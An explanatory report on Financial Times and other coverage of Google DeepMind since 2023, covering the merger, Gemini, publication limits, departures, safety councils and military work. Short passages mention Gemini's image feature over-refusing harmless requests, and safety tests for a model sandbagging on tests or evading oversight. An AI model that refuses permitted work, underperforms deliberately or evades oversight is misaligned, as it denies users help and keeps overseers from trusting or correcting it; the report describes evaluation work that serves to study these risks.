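# Financial Times reporting on Google DeepMind since the 2023 merger with Google Brain

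## DeepMind, Google Brain and the merger of April 2023

Google DeepMind is the main artificial intelligence laboratory of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Google formed it on 20 April 2023 by merging DeepMind, a London company it had bought in 2014, with Google Brain, its own deep-learning team in California. Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, led the merged lab as chief executive until August 2026, when he became chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). The lab builds Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, and does scientific research of the kind that first made DeepMind famous.

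The Financial Times (FT), a London business newspaper owned by the Japanese media group Nikkei, has covered Google DeepMind since the merger. Tobitt (2025), in *Financial Times reports global revenue boost to £540m for 2024*, reported that the paper had 1.48 million paying readers and that about four in five subscribers have access through company-wide deals. Some 70% of subscribers are outside the UK, according to Flashes & Flames' *How FT became much more than a newspaper*. These readers have practical reasons to follow the lab. Its owner, Alphabet, is one of the world's most valuable listed companies, earns most of its revenue from advertising, and uses the lab's models to compete with chatbots that could draw people away from Google search. This report draws on other outlets' accounts of the FT's articles.

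### Two labs in one company

Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, when most researchers thought the goal was remote. Their early work, starting with Atari video games, relied on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score and adjusts itself to score higher. In 2016 their program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one. In 2020 AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape, reached an accuracy comparable to laboratory methods. These scientific successes had little bearing on Google's products. Alba and Love (2023) reported in Bloomberg's *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* that DeepMind had a reputation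 within Google for ideas that might have no direct use in the company's products.

Google Brain began a year after DeepMind, as a collaboration between the Google engineers Jeff Dean and Greg Corrado and the Stanford professor Andrew Ng. In 2012 the team trained a large neural network on 10 million images from YouTube, and the network learned to pick out cats without labelled examples. Much of the team's later work had immediate practical uses. It released TensorFlow, a free software toolkit for building AI models, in 2015, and rebuilt Google Translate around neural networks a year later. In 2017 Google researchers, several of them from Brain, published the transformer, a network design that interprets each word by weighing it against the words around it. Nearly every large language model since has used some version of it.

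The two groups worked separately for nine years under the same owner, and they did not get on. The Next Web wrote of an internal rivalry, and SiliconANGLE's *Google merges its DeepMind and Google Brain AI research groups* (2023) mentioned reports that DeepMind had been at odds with Google's own AI researchers. Neither outlet gave a cause, but the groups' structure suggests one. Brain sat inside Google Research, close to the product teams, while DeepMind was a separate Alphabet unit overseas whose founders were trying to gain more independence from the parent company. Both groups were also competing for the same scarce researchers and the same computing power.

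### What DeepMind's founders asked for

DeepMind sold itself to Google in 2014 because its research needed more money than its investors could supply. Facebook and Elon Musk had also courted the company. According to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby argues in a biography of Hassabis that the sale gave DeepMind a parent with plenty of cash, something OpenAI and Anthropic are still scrambling for. Reports of the price differ. Center for Journalism Ethics' *Do data robots need their own set of ethics?* gives $400 million, Silicon UK's *Alphabet To Merge AI Units Deepmind And Google Brain* gives $500 million, and The Next Web gives £400 million, then roughly $650 million.

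The founders attached conditions to the sale. The one that drew attention at the time was an ethics board to oversee the technology's safety. The Center for Journalism Ethics called the board the most striking element of the deal. Suleyman pushed for the board harder than the other leaders did, according to *Book review*, a post about Mallaby's biography on the discussion site LessWrong.

In 2019, The Economist's magazine 1843 published a fuller account of the terms. According to 9to5Google's summary of the article, the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement the year before the purchase. The agreement barred Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind ever built. Futurism, drawing on the same article, added that Hassabis and his original team controlled this board, rather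 than Google.

If that is right, Google paid several hundred million dollars for DeepMind and signed away the most valuable thing it might ever make. The evidence is thin. The magazine attributed the contract to a person familiar with the transaction, and both companies declined to say who sat on the board. The central promise also depended on an event that had not happened, so nobody could see whether it would be kept. Google got its way on more ordinary matters. DeepMind set up a health division in 2016 to help hospitals run more smoothly and monitor patients, and Google took over the work in 2018.

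By then the founders wanted more than a review board. They spent years negotiating for legal distance from Google, but Alphabet ended the talks in April 2021. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) relayed the Wall Street Journal's report on the failed talks. DeepMind's leaders had proposed several options, including a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by non-profit groups. According to people who knew of the plans, the leaders believed that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were trying to build. Google replied that this made no sense after all the money it had put in. The founders seem to have had little leverage left, since the money that had drawn them to Google in 2014 also kept the lab running.

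Singh also reported that an ethics board staffed mostly with Google executives would review DeepMind's work from then on. This is hard to reconcile with the board in the 1843 article, which answered to Hassabis's team. Perhaps there were two boards with different jobs, or perhaps control of a single board had changed. Outsiders could not tell because the contract and the membership were secret.

### April 2023

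OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Next Web recalled that Google's managers had reportedly declared a "code red" over the threat to the search engine. The chatbot ran on a transformer, a Google invention, which probably added to the alarm. *Book review* quotes what Hassabis told Mallaby about five months after ChatGPT took off, probably around the time of the merger. "This is wartime," he said, adding that OpenAI and Microsoft had "literally parked the tanks on the lawn."

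Google began bringing the labs together before it announced the merger. In February 2023 Alphabet told investors that it would stop counting DeepMind among its "Other Bets", its category for long-term investments, and would report the lab under corporate costs because other parts of the business now used its technology. Alba and Love saw this as part of the same consolidation. News outlets reported in March that the two labs were jointly building a model to compete with OpenAI's GPT-4. SiliconANGLE reported a belief that the model might have as many as a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network sets during training. The outlet did not name the model. Google released its first Gemini models that December.

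Sundar Pichai, chief executive of both Google and Alphabet, announced the merger to staff on 20 April. Google published his memo, and Google DeepMind (2023) published the one Hassabis sent. The two memos set out who would do what, and press reports identified most of the jobs these people had held before.

| Person | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | Chief executive of DeepMind | Chief executive of Google DeepMind |
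| Jeff Dean | Head of Google's AI and research work | Chief scientist of Google, serving both Google DeepMind and Google Research and reporting to Pichai |
| Koray Kavukcuoglu | Vice-president of research at DeepMind | Leader of the new Scientific Board, with Ghahramani reporting to him |
| Zoubin Ghahramani | Vice-president at Google Brain | Member of the research leadership team |
| Eli Collins | Vice-president of products at Google Research | Vice-president of product at Google DeepMind |
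| James Manyika | Senior vice-president for technology and society | Same post, plus head of what remained of Google Research |

On paper, the London side did well. DeepMind's chief executive took charge of the whole unit, its head of research chaired the board that would oversee the unit's scientific direction, and a Brain vice-president now reported to a DeepMind one. But DeepMind's leaders had gained authority inside Google after spending years asking for distance from it. Silicon UK wrote that the move might end DeepMind's existence as an independent unit. The Decoder's *With Google Deepmind, Pichai is putting all his chips on one card* called it the end of an era and said that many of the scientists behind the two labs' best-known work had already left. Jeremy Hunt, then Britain's chancellor of the exchequer, welcomed the combined unit, which he described as based in the UK.

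Pichai's main reason was speed. He wrote that one team with Google's computing power behind it would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI", and that Dean's first big project would be a series of multimodal models, which handle several kinds of data such as text and images. Hassabis also wanted faster work, along with closer collaboration and simpler decisions. He promised to work with Google's product divisions on research and products that would improve billions of lives, which was a real change of role for a lab with DeepMind's reputation inside the company.

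### Faster and safer

Both memos paired speed with safety. Pichai wrote that the new unit would help Google build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly". Hassabis argued that the lab needed to move faster because building such systems safely meant solving some of the hardest scientific and engineering problems of the time.

The claim can be defended, although neither man explained how. Two rival labs under one owner have a reason to race each other, and a merger removes it. A single lab can also apply one set of tests to its models. And DeepMind's founders, who had worried about AGI for longer than most people in the industry, would now be in charge of Google's largest systems. Before the merger, they had no say over what Brain built.

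The details Google announced give that case little support, because they include no mechanism for making faster development safer. The one new oversight body was the Scientific Board, whose task, according to Hassabis's memo, was to oversee "research progress and direction". Neither Hassabis nor Pichai named a safety post or a safety committee, though this report later discusses the bodies that did this work after the merger. Pichai also listed "responsible AI" among the subjects that would stay with Google Research under Manyika, outside the unit that was to build the most powerful models. DeepMind's existing safety arrangements may have carried over and not seemed worth mentioning in a staff memo.

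Google's behaviour that spring also gave some grounds for doubt. The day before the announcement, Bloomberg reported that the rush to release generative AI products had left some employees demoralised. Alba and Love noted in their article on the merger that workers said Google was compromising on misinformation and other harms to catch up with ChatGPT. Those complaints concerned Google's products, not DeepMind's research, but the merger was meant to bring the two closer together.

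People who follow the risks of advanced AI were uneasy too. In online discussions, some asked whether DeepMind's safety researchers would keep their standing or end up making chatbots more polite. One commenter concluded from Hassabis's phrase "Sundar is announcing" that the merger had been forced on him. The phrase is weak evidence for that, and in the same memo Hassabis called himself "incredibly excited" to lead the unit. None of these commenters claimed inside knowledge, but the history of the failed talks made it reasonable to ask how much say DeepMind's leaders would have the next time safety conflicted with a launch date.

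### The FT's coverage and its unnamed sources

The FT covered the merger in an article headlined "Google's DeepMind-Brain merger: tech giant regroups for AI battle". Fortune also emphasised competition, republishing the Bloomberg report by Alba and Love under a headline that described Google as "playing catch up".

Much of what newspapers learn about a lab like Google DeepMind comes from people who do not want to be named. The reporter and usually an editor know who they are, but readers see only a description such as "a person familiar with the matter". Staff who talk to the press without permission can lose their jobs, so a newspaper that insisted on names would mostly print what the company wanted to tell it.

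The Financial Times' *FT Editorial Code of Practice* (2021) asked for at least two independent sources for each story, as a rule of thumb. The paper revised the code in November 2023. The *FT Editorial Code of Practice* (2024) requires two sources if a story contains contentious allegations, and an editor must approve any exception before publication. Reporters should name sources where appropriate and otherwise describe them as precisely as they can without exposing them. A company that objects to a story and is not satisfied with the paper's response can go to a complaints commissioner appointed by the FT. The FT does not belong to the Independent Press Standards Organisation, the regulator that many British newspapers have joined.

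Two sources are better than one, but they can share a grievance or be repeating what they heard in the same meeting. The older rule guarded against this by requiring sources to be "independent", a word the newer rule omits.

Bloomberg's use of unnamed sources was most helpful in its reporting on Jeff Dean. Pichai described Dean's new post as an "elevated role", but two unnamed people told Alba and Love that Dean was leaving management and would no longer oversee large teams. Readers could check this against Pichai's memo, which gave Dean a title and a set of projects and had him report directly to Pichai, but mentioned no staff reporting to Dean. The two accounts are consistent, but the sources' account told readers more. The same reporters' claim that employees were demoralised is harder to check, because companies seldom publish documents that would confirm or refute it.

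## Gemini and the shift from research to products, 2023 to 2025

Google released its first Gemini models on 6 December 2023, less than eight months after the merger. Pichai and Hassabis (2023) announced them jointly in *Introducing Gemini*. Pichai called them the first realisation of the vision behind Google DeepMind, according to Silicon UK's *Google Offers Gemini AI Model To Challenge GPT-4*. The name is Latin for "twins" and refers partly to the two labs.

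Pichai's April memo had promised multimodal models, and the merged lab delivered them. According to Google's *Learn more about Gemini, our most capable AI model* (2023), the company built Gemini from the ground up to work with text, images, audio, video and code. It came in three sizes: Ultra (the most capable), Pro (for general use) and Nano (for phones). Platformer's *Google unveils Gemini* quoted Google's claim that Ultra beat the previous state of the art on 30 of 32 widely used academic tests. Google's Bard chatbot switched to Pro on launch day, but the public could not use Ultra until February 2024.

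That same month Google paused a new feature of its chatbot, just renamed Gemini, that generated pictures of people, because some of the pictures were inaccurate or offensive. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, apologised about three weeks after the feature's launch. Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* summarised the two causes he gave. Google had tuned the feature to show a wide range of people without allowing for requests where that was plainly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

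Google's chatbot team worked for Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran the search and advertising unit, rather than for Hassabis. In a statement quoted by the technology site Thurrott, Raghavan said that the Gemini app was a separate product from Google's underlying AI models and that its pictures came from a model called Imagen 2. So ten months after the merger, one group built Google's main models and another decided how the public would use them. The episode reflects badly on that arrangement, but it is weak evidence about the quality of the merged lab's research.

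In October 2024, Pichai moved the chatbot team into Google DeepMind and appointed a new head of search. The Information called the changes a belated correction. In its view, Pichai had made a mistake in 2023 by putting both research groups under Hassabis without giving him oversight of how AI products reached users, and this had held Google back in competing with OpenAI.

Hassabis was now responsible for both a consumer chatbot and the models behind it. That probably changed how managers viewed the lab's papers, because a finding that a competitor's model did better on some task was now bad publicity for the lab's own product as well as a research result.

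### The FT's report on publication limits

On 1 April 2025 the FT's Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. They cited seven current and former research scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

Other outlets' summaries of the article described the process roughly as follows. A researcher who wants to release a paper submits it to publication review, the lab's internal approval process. Several people must approve it, according to Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). *Shifting Tides*, one of the fuller accounts, from the personal blog joshuaberkowitz.us, added that researchers must convince these people that the paper is worth publishing. If the paper concerns generative AI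 and the lab considers it "strategic", the lab can hold it for up to six months, and some papers never come out. None of these summaries explained who decides what counts as strategic, which is a large gap because a broad reading of the word would cover much of the work at a lab whose main job is building Gemini.

Three former scientists told the FT that the lab was reluctant to release ideas that competitors could use, or results that made Gemini look weak beside models such as OpenAI's GPT-4. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reported that the lab refused to publish some such papers. ITdaily also reported that the lab had blocked some studies of flaws in other companies' models because it did not want to seem hostile.

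The article also described a wider change in priorities. According to ITdaily, teams working on commercial Gemini products had better access to resources than research teams. In *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, Márquez quoted a current researcher who could not imagine the lab releasing the transformer paper today.

Google DeepMind did not deny that its policy had changed. It said it remained committed to publishing and was updating its rules so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider field. According to joshuaberkowitz.us, it also argued that telling researchers early what they could publish saved them wasted effort, and said it still released hundreds of papers a year. That number does not resolve the complaint, because a lab could publish hundreds of papers and still hold back the few that would help its competitors or embarrass its product.

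The sharpest disagreement was over a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT. The lab had allegedly blocked it, along with one that compared Gemini unfavourably with GPT-4. The company replied that it follows responsible disclosure, the practice of privately telling a product's maker about a security flaw and allowing time for a fix before publishing.

SC Media reported that a team led by Google DeepMind had extracted several megabytes of ChatGPT's training data for about $200. The researchers told OpenAI on 30 August 2023 and published 90 days later, on 28 November, when they believed it was safe. This suggests that the lab was willing, at least in 2023, to publish an awkward finding about its main competitor. But responsible disclosure explains only a delay, and the allegation in the FT's article was that the lab had stopped a paper altogether. The 2023 case also came more than a year before that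 article, and the lab's publication rules may have tightened in between.

### How well the evidence holds up

Nicholas Carlini, who studies how machine-learning systems fail under attack, had made a similar complaint under his own name four weeks before the FT did. In *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025), he explained why he was leaving for Anthropic after seven years, having joined Google Brain in 2018. He wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably more difficult, and that he had managed to publish only because he was willing to force papers through regardless of the rules. He blamed the lab's leadership but praised his colleagues and immediate managers.

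Carlini kept the details of his complaints private, and he was joining a competitor. But he gave his account under his own name and described the same approval process as the FT's sources. His account and the company's own reply make it hard to doubt the general claim that review had become stricter. The claims about particular blocked papers are weaker because they depend on the FT's unnamed scientists.

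It is less clear when the change began. ITdaily traced it to the merger, and Carlini also linked his frustration to Brain's absorption into DeepMind. But according to a Washington Post report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*, Jeff Dean told Google's AI researchers in February 2023, two months before the merger, to hold off sharing their work with the outside world. Dean had run his department much like a university, and it had published nearly 500 studies since 2019. So Google's American researchers were already under pressure to keep quiet before Hassabis took charge of Brain. ChatGPT seems the more likely starting point, though the merged lab's managers may well have gone further than Dean did.

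### Secrecy and its costs

Google has a good commercial reason to be careful about what it publishes, since OpenAI built ChatGPT using the transformer, which Google had published. A company that pays for expensive research has no general duty to share the results with its competitors. A six-month embargo is fairly mild, since the paper is eventually published.

There is also a safety argument for secrecy, which concerns racing between developers. If a lab publishes a cheaper way to train powerful models, every other developer can use it, including those that take fewer precautions. Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's work on AGI safety, touched on this argument in an interview recorded on 4 December 2025 for the 80,000 Hours podcast. Speaking for himself, he said that companies could consider it a high priority to keep their algorithmic progress secret. He was fairly uncertain about this,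 but anyone who took the idea seriously would have to weigh each disclosure to outsiders against the risk of a leak.

Both arguments apply to methods that somebody could copy. They are much weaker reasons for withholding a result in which Gemini does worse than GPT-4. Such a paper gives competitors little to build on, but customers and regulators could learn from it. Carlini took a similar view. He accepted that a company might keep its work on training better models and designing products to itself, but thought that safety should not be a competitive advantage and that researchers should publish on it. Security flaws need some care because attackers read papers too, but a lab can manage that risk without suppressing the research, as with the 90 days that OpenAI had in 2023.

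The new publication rules could do considerable harm to science. DeepMind produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers in 2022, according to figures from the search startup Zeta Alpha reported by the European technology site Sifted (Smith, 2023, *Why top AI talent is leaving Google's DeepMind*). Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, chief executive of the Norwegian startup Iris.ai, told The Next Web that the rules ended an era of openness, and doubted that the lab would now release a project like AlphaFold so readily. The transformer is a better example than AlphaFold, because the reported embargo was aimed at generative AI rather than biology, and because Google benefited from much of what other researchers built with the transformer.

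Papers are the main public record of scientists' work, and universities and other labs hire based on them. ITdaily relayed one researcher's view that being unable to publish ruins a research career, and reported that some people had left for this reason. Even a six-month delay can hurt, because somebody elsewhere may publish the same idea first.

The effect on safety research is harder to judge. Google DeepMind did not stop publishing it. Fortune's *DeepMind* page lists an article of 4 April 2025, three days after the FT's report, about a 145-page paper from the lab on the dangers of AGI. But a paper about future risks in general does not make a current product look bad. Carlini was concerned about work on the security and flaws of existing systems, and his experience suggests that this work was harmed.

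Google was also slow that spring to release its own safety findings on Gemini. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the company made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in late March without the usual safety report, in apparent violation of promises to the US government and at international summits. Google published a six-page document three weeks after the release. In August, British lawmakers called the delay a breach of trust, while the company stood by its testing and reporting (Fortune, 2025). The delay left outsiders more dependent on independent research into Gemini's weaknesses, at a time when the lab's own scientists were saying that such research was difficult to publish. The delay is not evidence about publication review, however, because a product safety report is different from a scientist's paper.

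### Gemini 3 and the return to "startup" habits

The shift towards products succeeded commercially in 2025. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November. According to Fortune (2026), it outperformed competing models and led OpenAI to declare a "code red", the phrase Google's managers had reportedly used about ChatGPT three years earlier. Alphabet's shares rose about 65% by the end of the year. In *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*, Lichtenberg (2026) credited the rise to Gemini 3 and a popular image generator called Nano Banana. By then about 750 million people were using Gemini each month.

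Hassabis gave the merger much of the credit. He told Fortune in February 2026 that even Google did not have enough computing power for two separate efforts to build the most advanced models. This argument is more concrete than anything in the 2023 memos. Training such a model ties up huge numbers of chips for months, and two teams that split the supply may each end up with a weaker model. But this is the account of the man who ran the merged lab, and nobody can know what the two labs would have built separately. Google also spent far more on computing in these years, and Alphabet's capital spending reached $91.4 billion in 2025.

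In April 2026, Hassabis said on the podcast 20VC that the lab had needed to return to its "startup or entrepreneurial roots", be scrappier and ship things quickly, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots*. He said he now spoke to Pichai every day, and that colleagues with 20 or 30 years in the industry had told him they had never known such intensity.

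DeepMind was once a startup, but an unusual one. A former employee who had worked with its ethics team told Smith that the early premise was to do only research, without trying to make money. DeepMind was never much in the habit of shipping products quickly. Two months earlier, Hassabis had described the same change to Fortune as a revival of Google's old "shipping culture", which fits the history better. Researchers who joined DeepMind for its academic freedom could reasonably have felt that it was not returning to its own roots.

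Hassabis did not simply give in to commercial pressure. Reuters (2025) interviewed people familiar with his career at Google and reported that his pursuit of advanced AI and desire for control had at times worked against the company's profits. He has also long argued that a lab needs enormous resources to reach AGI, and Gemini is how Google justifies spending them.

### Who left, and why

Before the first Gemini release, some researchers had already decided that the new lab did not suit them. In November 2023, Smith counted 16 former DeepMind employees who had started companies in the previous twelve months, up from seven the year before. Sid Jayakumar, who had spent seven years at the lab before founding a startup, said morale was low among some of the people doing more fundamental research because the work they were hired for was no longer the priority. But he thought the change was right,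 and said he would have worried more if the lab had kept its focus on open-ended research.

By August 2026, Zeki Data, a British company that tracks the movement of technical staff, had analysed public information on 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering jobs at ten companies. Nolan (2026) reported the results in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. In the second quarter of 2023, Google DeepMind hired about 12 such people for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about two. Over roughly the same period, its share of this kind of hiring in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49% to 18.6%. Of those who left in the latest twelve months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

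Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, and the firm's researchers suggested that the rules may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions. That is plausible, and it was true for Carlini, but the figures cannot establish that it was true for anyone else.

The period covered begins in the quarter of the merger and spans more than three years, during which almost everything about the lab changed. By 2026 the lab had taken over a chatbot and reorganised its work around Gemini, while Anthropic and OpenAI had become much larger employers. The publication rules also have no clear starting date, given Dean's instruction of February 2023, so the periods before and after them can't be cleanly compared.

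The measures are also easy to misread. A lab that hires 1,200 people and loses 100 has a ratio of 12 to 1. If it hires only 200 the next year and loses another 100, the ratio drops to 2 to 1, even though departures have not risen. Departures from Google DeepMind probably did rise, judging by the number of well-known scientists who left in 2026, but the ratio does not measure the increase. The company's regional share of hiring could also fall simply because other companies were hiring faster.

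Three current and two former employees gave Nolan other explanations: large cash offers from competitors, frustration over Google's place in the AI race, poor morale, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. That June, Hassabis told Semafor that people were moving between all the leading labs.

Data on who left and where they went do not establish whether rules on generative AI drove people out. Specialists in language models and multimodal systems made up 19.2% of those who left and 15.6% of those who joined, as one would expect if the rules were driving people out, but competitors also want to hire these specialists most. And Anthropic, the most common destination, does not publish its work on training better models either, by Carlini's account. A security researcher might gain freedom by moving there, but somebody who wanted to publish an advance like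 the transformer probably would not.

Thirteen of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors have left, according to Zeki. PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* relayed a July 2026 FT report that Google had reassigned most of the original AlphaFold authors within the past year. Some moved to Gemini and others to enzyme design, genomics, nuclear fusion or Alphabet's drug-discovery company, Isomorphic Labs. A reassignment gives a biologist a reason to leave that is unrelated to the embargo on generative AI papers. Separating these causes would require comparing departures from teams the embargo affected with departures from teams it didn't, before and after it took effect.

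## Safety bodies, military work and staff protest

Google DeepMind has at least two safety committees, though the memos announcing the 2023 merger named none. Google DeepMind (2025) described both in a post about preparing for AGI. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews the lab's research, projects and outside collaborations against Google's AI Principles, its public rules for AI work. The council's co-chairs at the time were Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the senior director of responsibility. The AGI Safety Council, led by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, studies the risks of AGI and recommends safety measures.

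The lab did not claim that either council could stop a release, and it named only their leaders. Teams may follow the advice of a council led by a founder or the chief operating officer even if it has no formal veto, but outsiders cannot tell whether a team has ever dropped a project on a council's advice. The ethics board from the 2014 sale would reportedly have had far more power.

A search for other outlets' accounts of FT reporting on these councils, government testing of the lab's models and Hassabis's views of AI risk found very little, though the FT may have covered all three at length. The main evidence is therefore Google's own documents, which are a better guide to what the company intends than to what it does.

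### The Frontier Safety Framework

In May 2024, Google first published a separate policy on releasing powerful models. Version 3.1 of that policy, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), is dated 17 April. It covers only severe risks, such as a model helping somebody build a biological weapon, and leaves lesser harms to other policies.

The main idea is to set thresholds in advance. Each of the five thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, is a degree of ability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if Google added no protections.

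| Threshold | What the model can do | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
| Cyberattacks | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm a reasonable expectation | Level 2+ |
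| Acceleration of AI research | Speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates (in actual use) | Level 3 |
| Automation of AI research | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | Level 4 |

The security levels follow a scale from the research organisation RAND for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Google added Level 2+, which has extra defences against insiders and well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state.

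Version 3.1 also added a lower tier, the Tracked Capability Level, for harm that would be significant but not severe. One of these levels covers the same weapons as the first row of the table. Another covers a model that understands its situation and evades basic oversight well enough that Google could no longer rule out the model seriously undermining human control.

Google tests each new frontier model against these levels before first releasing it to outside users. Testers try to draw out the model's full ability, for instance by giving it tools and more computing power, because users will do the same. Each critical level has an alert threshold set slightly below it, in case the model improves before the next round of tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks without reaching the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. When a model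 crosses an alert threshold, Google must draw up a response plan. The plan usually adds safeguards, but Google can raise the threshold instead if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level.

A model that does reach a critical level needs a safety case, a written argument that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Under the framework, Google may release the model only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts that argument, but Google does not say who that is. In the single paragraph on governance, Google writes that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization", but it does not name either of the two councils, which are obvious candidates. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside critique published on Substack, welcomed the new lower tier and the stronger security standard but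 called the governance section thin. It also objected that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

Google has a lot of discretion in making that judgement. When it weighs the risk of misuse, it can take account of what other companies have already released. If a competitor's model has the same dangerous ability and weaker safeguards, Google's release probably adds little danger. This reasoning is sound for any single release, but if every developer follows it, the least careful company sets the standard for the rest. Google partly concedes the problem, writing that some protections will work for society only if all the relevant organisations provide them.

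Under the framework, Google has to show that its safeguards against the three misuse risks are adequate only before it releases a model outside the company. For the AI-research risks, it must also do so before high-risk uses inside Google, such as building security infrastructure. Neither requirement applies to further development, so Google could keep developing a model that it thought too dangerous to release, although it must protect the weights to a standard it considers adequate.

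Google does not guarantee governments a role, writing only that it "may" involve them in its testing where appropriate. It aims to share information with the authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. When Gemini 2.5 Pro came out in 2025 without its safety report, Fortune asked whether American or British government evaluators had received the model, and Google did not answer.

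### From test to release: Gemini 4 Argon

Gemini 4 Argon is the latest flagship Gemini model with a published safety report. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long, and its structure follows the framework closely. For chemical, biological and similar weapons, the assessors first worked out how an attacker might use the model, then compared its abilities with the critical and tracked levels and reported on tests by independent outsiders. They also considered whether Argon had recognised the tests and deliberately done badly, which could make a dangerous model look safe. They assessed the risks of cyberattacks and manipulation in a similar way, again with outside testers.

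The assessors also examined how well safeguards held up against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules) in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology.

In the chapter on loss of control, Argon's assessors had a defined threshold to test against for misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend. A year earlier, when Google assessed Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it had only an "exploratory approach" to misalignment. Argon's assessors also looked at whether AI was speeding up Google's own research. They found no significant acceleration of the whole process, though AI was automating some parts of it with people still involved.

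If that finding is right, Argon is below the first of the two AI-research levels, but the finding is very hard to check. The framework lets Google judge these levels partly from its own experience of how fast its research is moving, on the reasoning that no outsider is likely to put much more effort into automating AI research than Google does. This is sensible, but it means the best evidence is inside the company.

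*Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on 30 September as "rolling out soon". Kavukcuoglu opened it to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 13 October. The same day, Dragan and Popa (2026) set out Google's approach to the model's safety in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. The model card, a shorter summary of design and testing, has the same date. Publishing these documents on the day of release was a clear improvement on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yet most independent researchers could not read about the tests until the public was using the model, and the framework does not require Google to publish who approved a release, or when.

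Constantin (2026) reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* that at the end of October Google gave a newer model, Gemini 4 Carbon, to cyber defenders before anyone else. The model beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a leading index. Google DeepMind's public list, *Model cards*, still had no entry for Carbon in late November.

There is a good argument for letting defenders find weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. The framework also lets Google skip the full capability assessment for low-risk releases to small groups, if the governance function agrees. Google may not have used that exemption for Carbon, and a card may come with a wider release. But in the meantime, outsiders had less information about the stronger model than about the weaker one.

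### The 2025 change to the AI Principles

Whether an army should use Gemini is a matter for the AI Principles, the standard that the Responsibility and Safety Council applies to projects. This testing does not cover the question, because Google's framework defines misuse as harm by "threat actors" and a government with a contract is a customer.

Google wrote its AI principles in 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The principles listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google deleted the list in February 2025. In the new text, it promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

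Hassabis and James Manyika defended the new approach in a blog post. They wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together. Hassabis and DeepMind's other founders had reportedly obtained a promise in 2014 that Google would keep their technology out of military use.

The change made it harder for council members to oppose a military project. A reviewer could previously reject a weapons contract by pointing to the list, but now has to argue that the likely harm outweighs the benefit, against colleagues who may know more about the contract and want the revenue. It is also harder for outsiders to hold the company to account, because showing that its oversight was inadequate is more difficult than catching it breaking a ban.

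The FT reported in April 2025 that staff in London were seeking to unionise over defence contracts and work with Israel. The search found no other outlet's account of that article, so the campaign's size and outcome remain unclear.

### The Pentagon agreement

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US military use its AI for classified work. On 1 May the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, named Google as one of eight companies with agreements covering classified networks (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*, 2026). *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that about 600 Google employees opposed the deal. That is a small fraction of Google's workforce, though others who opposed it may not have signed because they feared for their jobs.

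Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, was one of the opponents. Kanchwala reported that Turner spent months urging stronger restrictions and resigned because he thought the agreement lacked safeguards against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance by AI.

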